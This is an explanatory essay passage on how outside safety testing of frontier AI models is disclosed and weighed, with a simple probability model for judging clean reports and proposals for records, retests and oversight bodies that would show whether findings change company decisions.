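The public often cannot tell whether anyone tested a model. In *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the outlet China Economic Review describes a study by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 releases by nine leading Chinese developers. The study found published safety results for 31 releases, and only nine of those had one at or before launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813, though the companies could have tested those models privately. Western records have gaps too. The UK AI Security Institute had tested frontier models for two years before it published its first analysis of trends,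 the *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

### The case that testing lends unearned credibility

Critics worry that outside testing mainly makes a company's decisions look better. Developers' descriptions of its purpose partly support this worry, because they describe outsiders helping to support the company's claims about its model. The Frontier Model Forum's *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) says that assessments may help to "confirm or build confidence in safety claims", and OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) says that they provide additional evidence for claims.

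Mother Jones applied this criticism to OpenAI's embedded evaluators, arguing that an investigation is not truly independent if the company has the final say on much of what outsiders examine and gives each group different terms. The magazine is not a neutral critic, because its parent organisation has sued OpenAI, but the limits it describes appear in the announcements by OpenAI and the evaluators.

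Some observers doubt that evaluations influence companies much, even when they are done well. Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks the safety practices of AI companies, wrote in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) that he did not expect companies' results to affect their safeguards or release decisions much. He was writing about tests that companies run themselves, and outsiders may be harder to ignore because they can speak publicly. But outsiders supply only part of the evidence. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 public system cards, classes 68% as internal, and finds that developers fund some of the outside ones.

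A favourable evaluation does deserve some weight, and how much depends on whether readers would have heard bad news. Let p be the chance, before testing, that a model has a serious fault. Let q be the chance that the evaluator would find such a fault and the public would hear of it. If the evaluator reports no fault, and assuming it never raises a false alarm, the remaining chance of a fault is:

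p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a fault. A thorough test with freedom to publish might report an existing fault 80% of the time, so a clean report would cut the chance of a fault to about 5%. A rushed test, or one under a contract that lets the company bury the result, might report it only 10% of the time, so a clean report would cut the chance only to about 18%. The two press releases could look identical, but a reader who gave them equal weight would trust the weaker evaluation too much.

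This is a reason to publish an evaluation's limits along with its results, but not to dismiss all cooperative testing. Both system cards that carried Apollo's findings in spring 2025 included embarrassing results, which companies that wanted only praise would have left out.

### Records that could settle the question

Evaluators and developers could settle much of this disagreement by keeping four kinds of record:

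- **The finding.** The evaluator would record the date, the exact model version, the severity, and whether the company's own staff already knew of the problem.
- **The decision.** The company would state whether it had fixed the problem, accepted the risk or disputed the result, and why.
- **The retest.** The evaluator would repeat the same test on the version the company released.
- **The release plan.** The company would write down its planned launch date and the results that would delay it before testing began, then log any changes.

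A retest must be compared with what the model could do before the company added protections. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) argue that companies should report test results from before and after adding safety measures, and say that most report only one set. Without the earlier test, a refusal might mean only that the model lacked the knowledge to answer.

If private cooperation works, these records should contain many faults that companies learned about from outsiders and fixed before launch, and serious findings should sometimes change a release date. If testing mostly gives companies credibility, they should usually have set the release date before the results arrived, and retests of the released product should find the same faults.

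Even with good records, an evaluator could mistake a coincidence for an effect, because developers also find and fix faults on their own. To check for this, it could report a random 50 of 100 low-risk jailbreaks immediately and the other 50 two months later. If the developer had by then fixed 40 of the reported jailbreaks and 25 of the unreported ones, the difference would be unlikely to be due to chance. The comparison would probably understate the effect, since fixing a reported jailbreak can also stop unreported ones. Withholding serious findings would be wrong because it would leave users exposed.

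Companies would object to publishing full records, which could reveal unreleased products or help attackers. Kalkar and colleagues propose an oversight body, which could instead use the full record to check whether a company had taken corrective action. They also want evaluators to share anonymous findings from many evaluations. A statement that developers had fixed 30 of 40 serious faults before release, for example, would reveal no trade secrets. It would be reliable only if every participating company had to report, since those that fixed the fewest faults would have the most reason not to.

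Records would not make developers repair their models. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, who formerly led responsible AI strategy at Meta, said that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools", according to Broadband Breakfast's *CDT's Miranda Bogen Presses for AI Audits That Can Change Company Behavior* (2026). Casper and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by comparing AI oversight with oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. They recommend formal procedures for responding to findings, fixing problems and verifying the fixes. A developer could still decide that a risk was acceptable, but it would have to tell someone with the authority to disagree.
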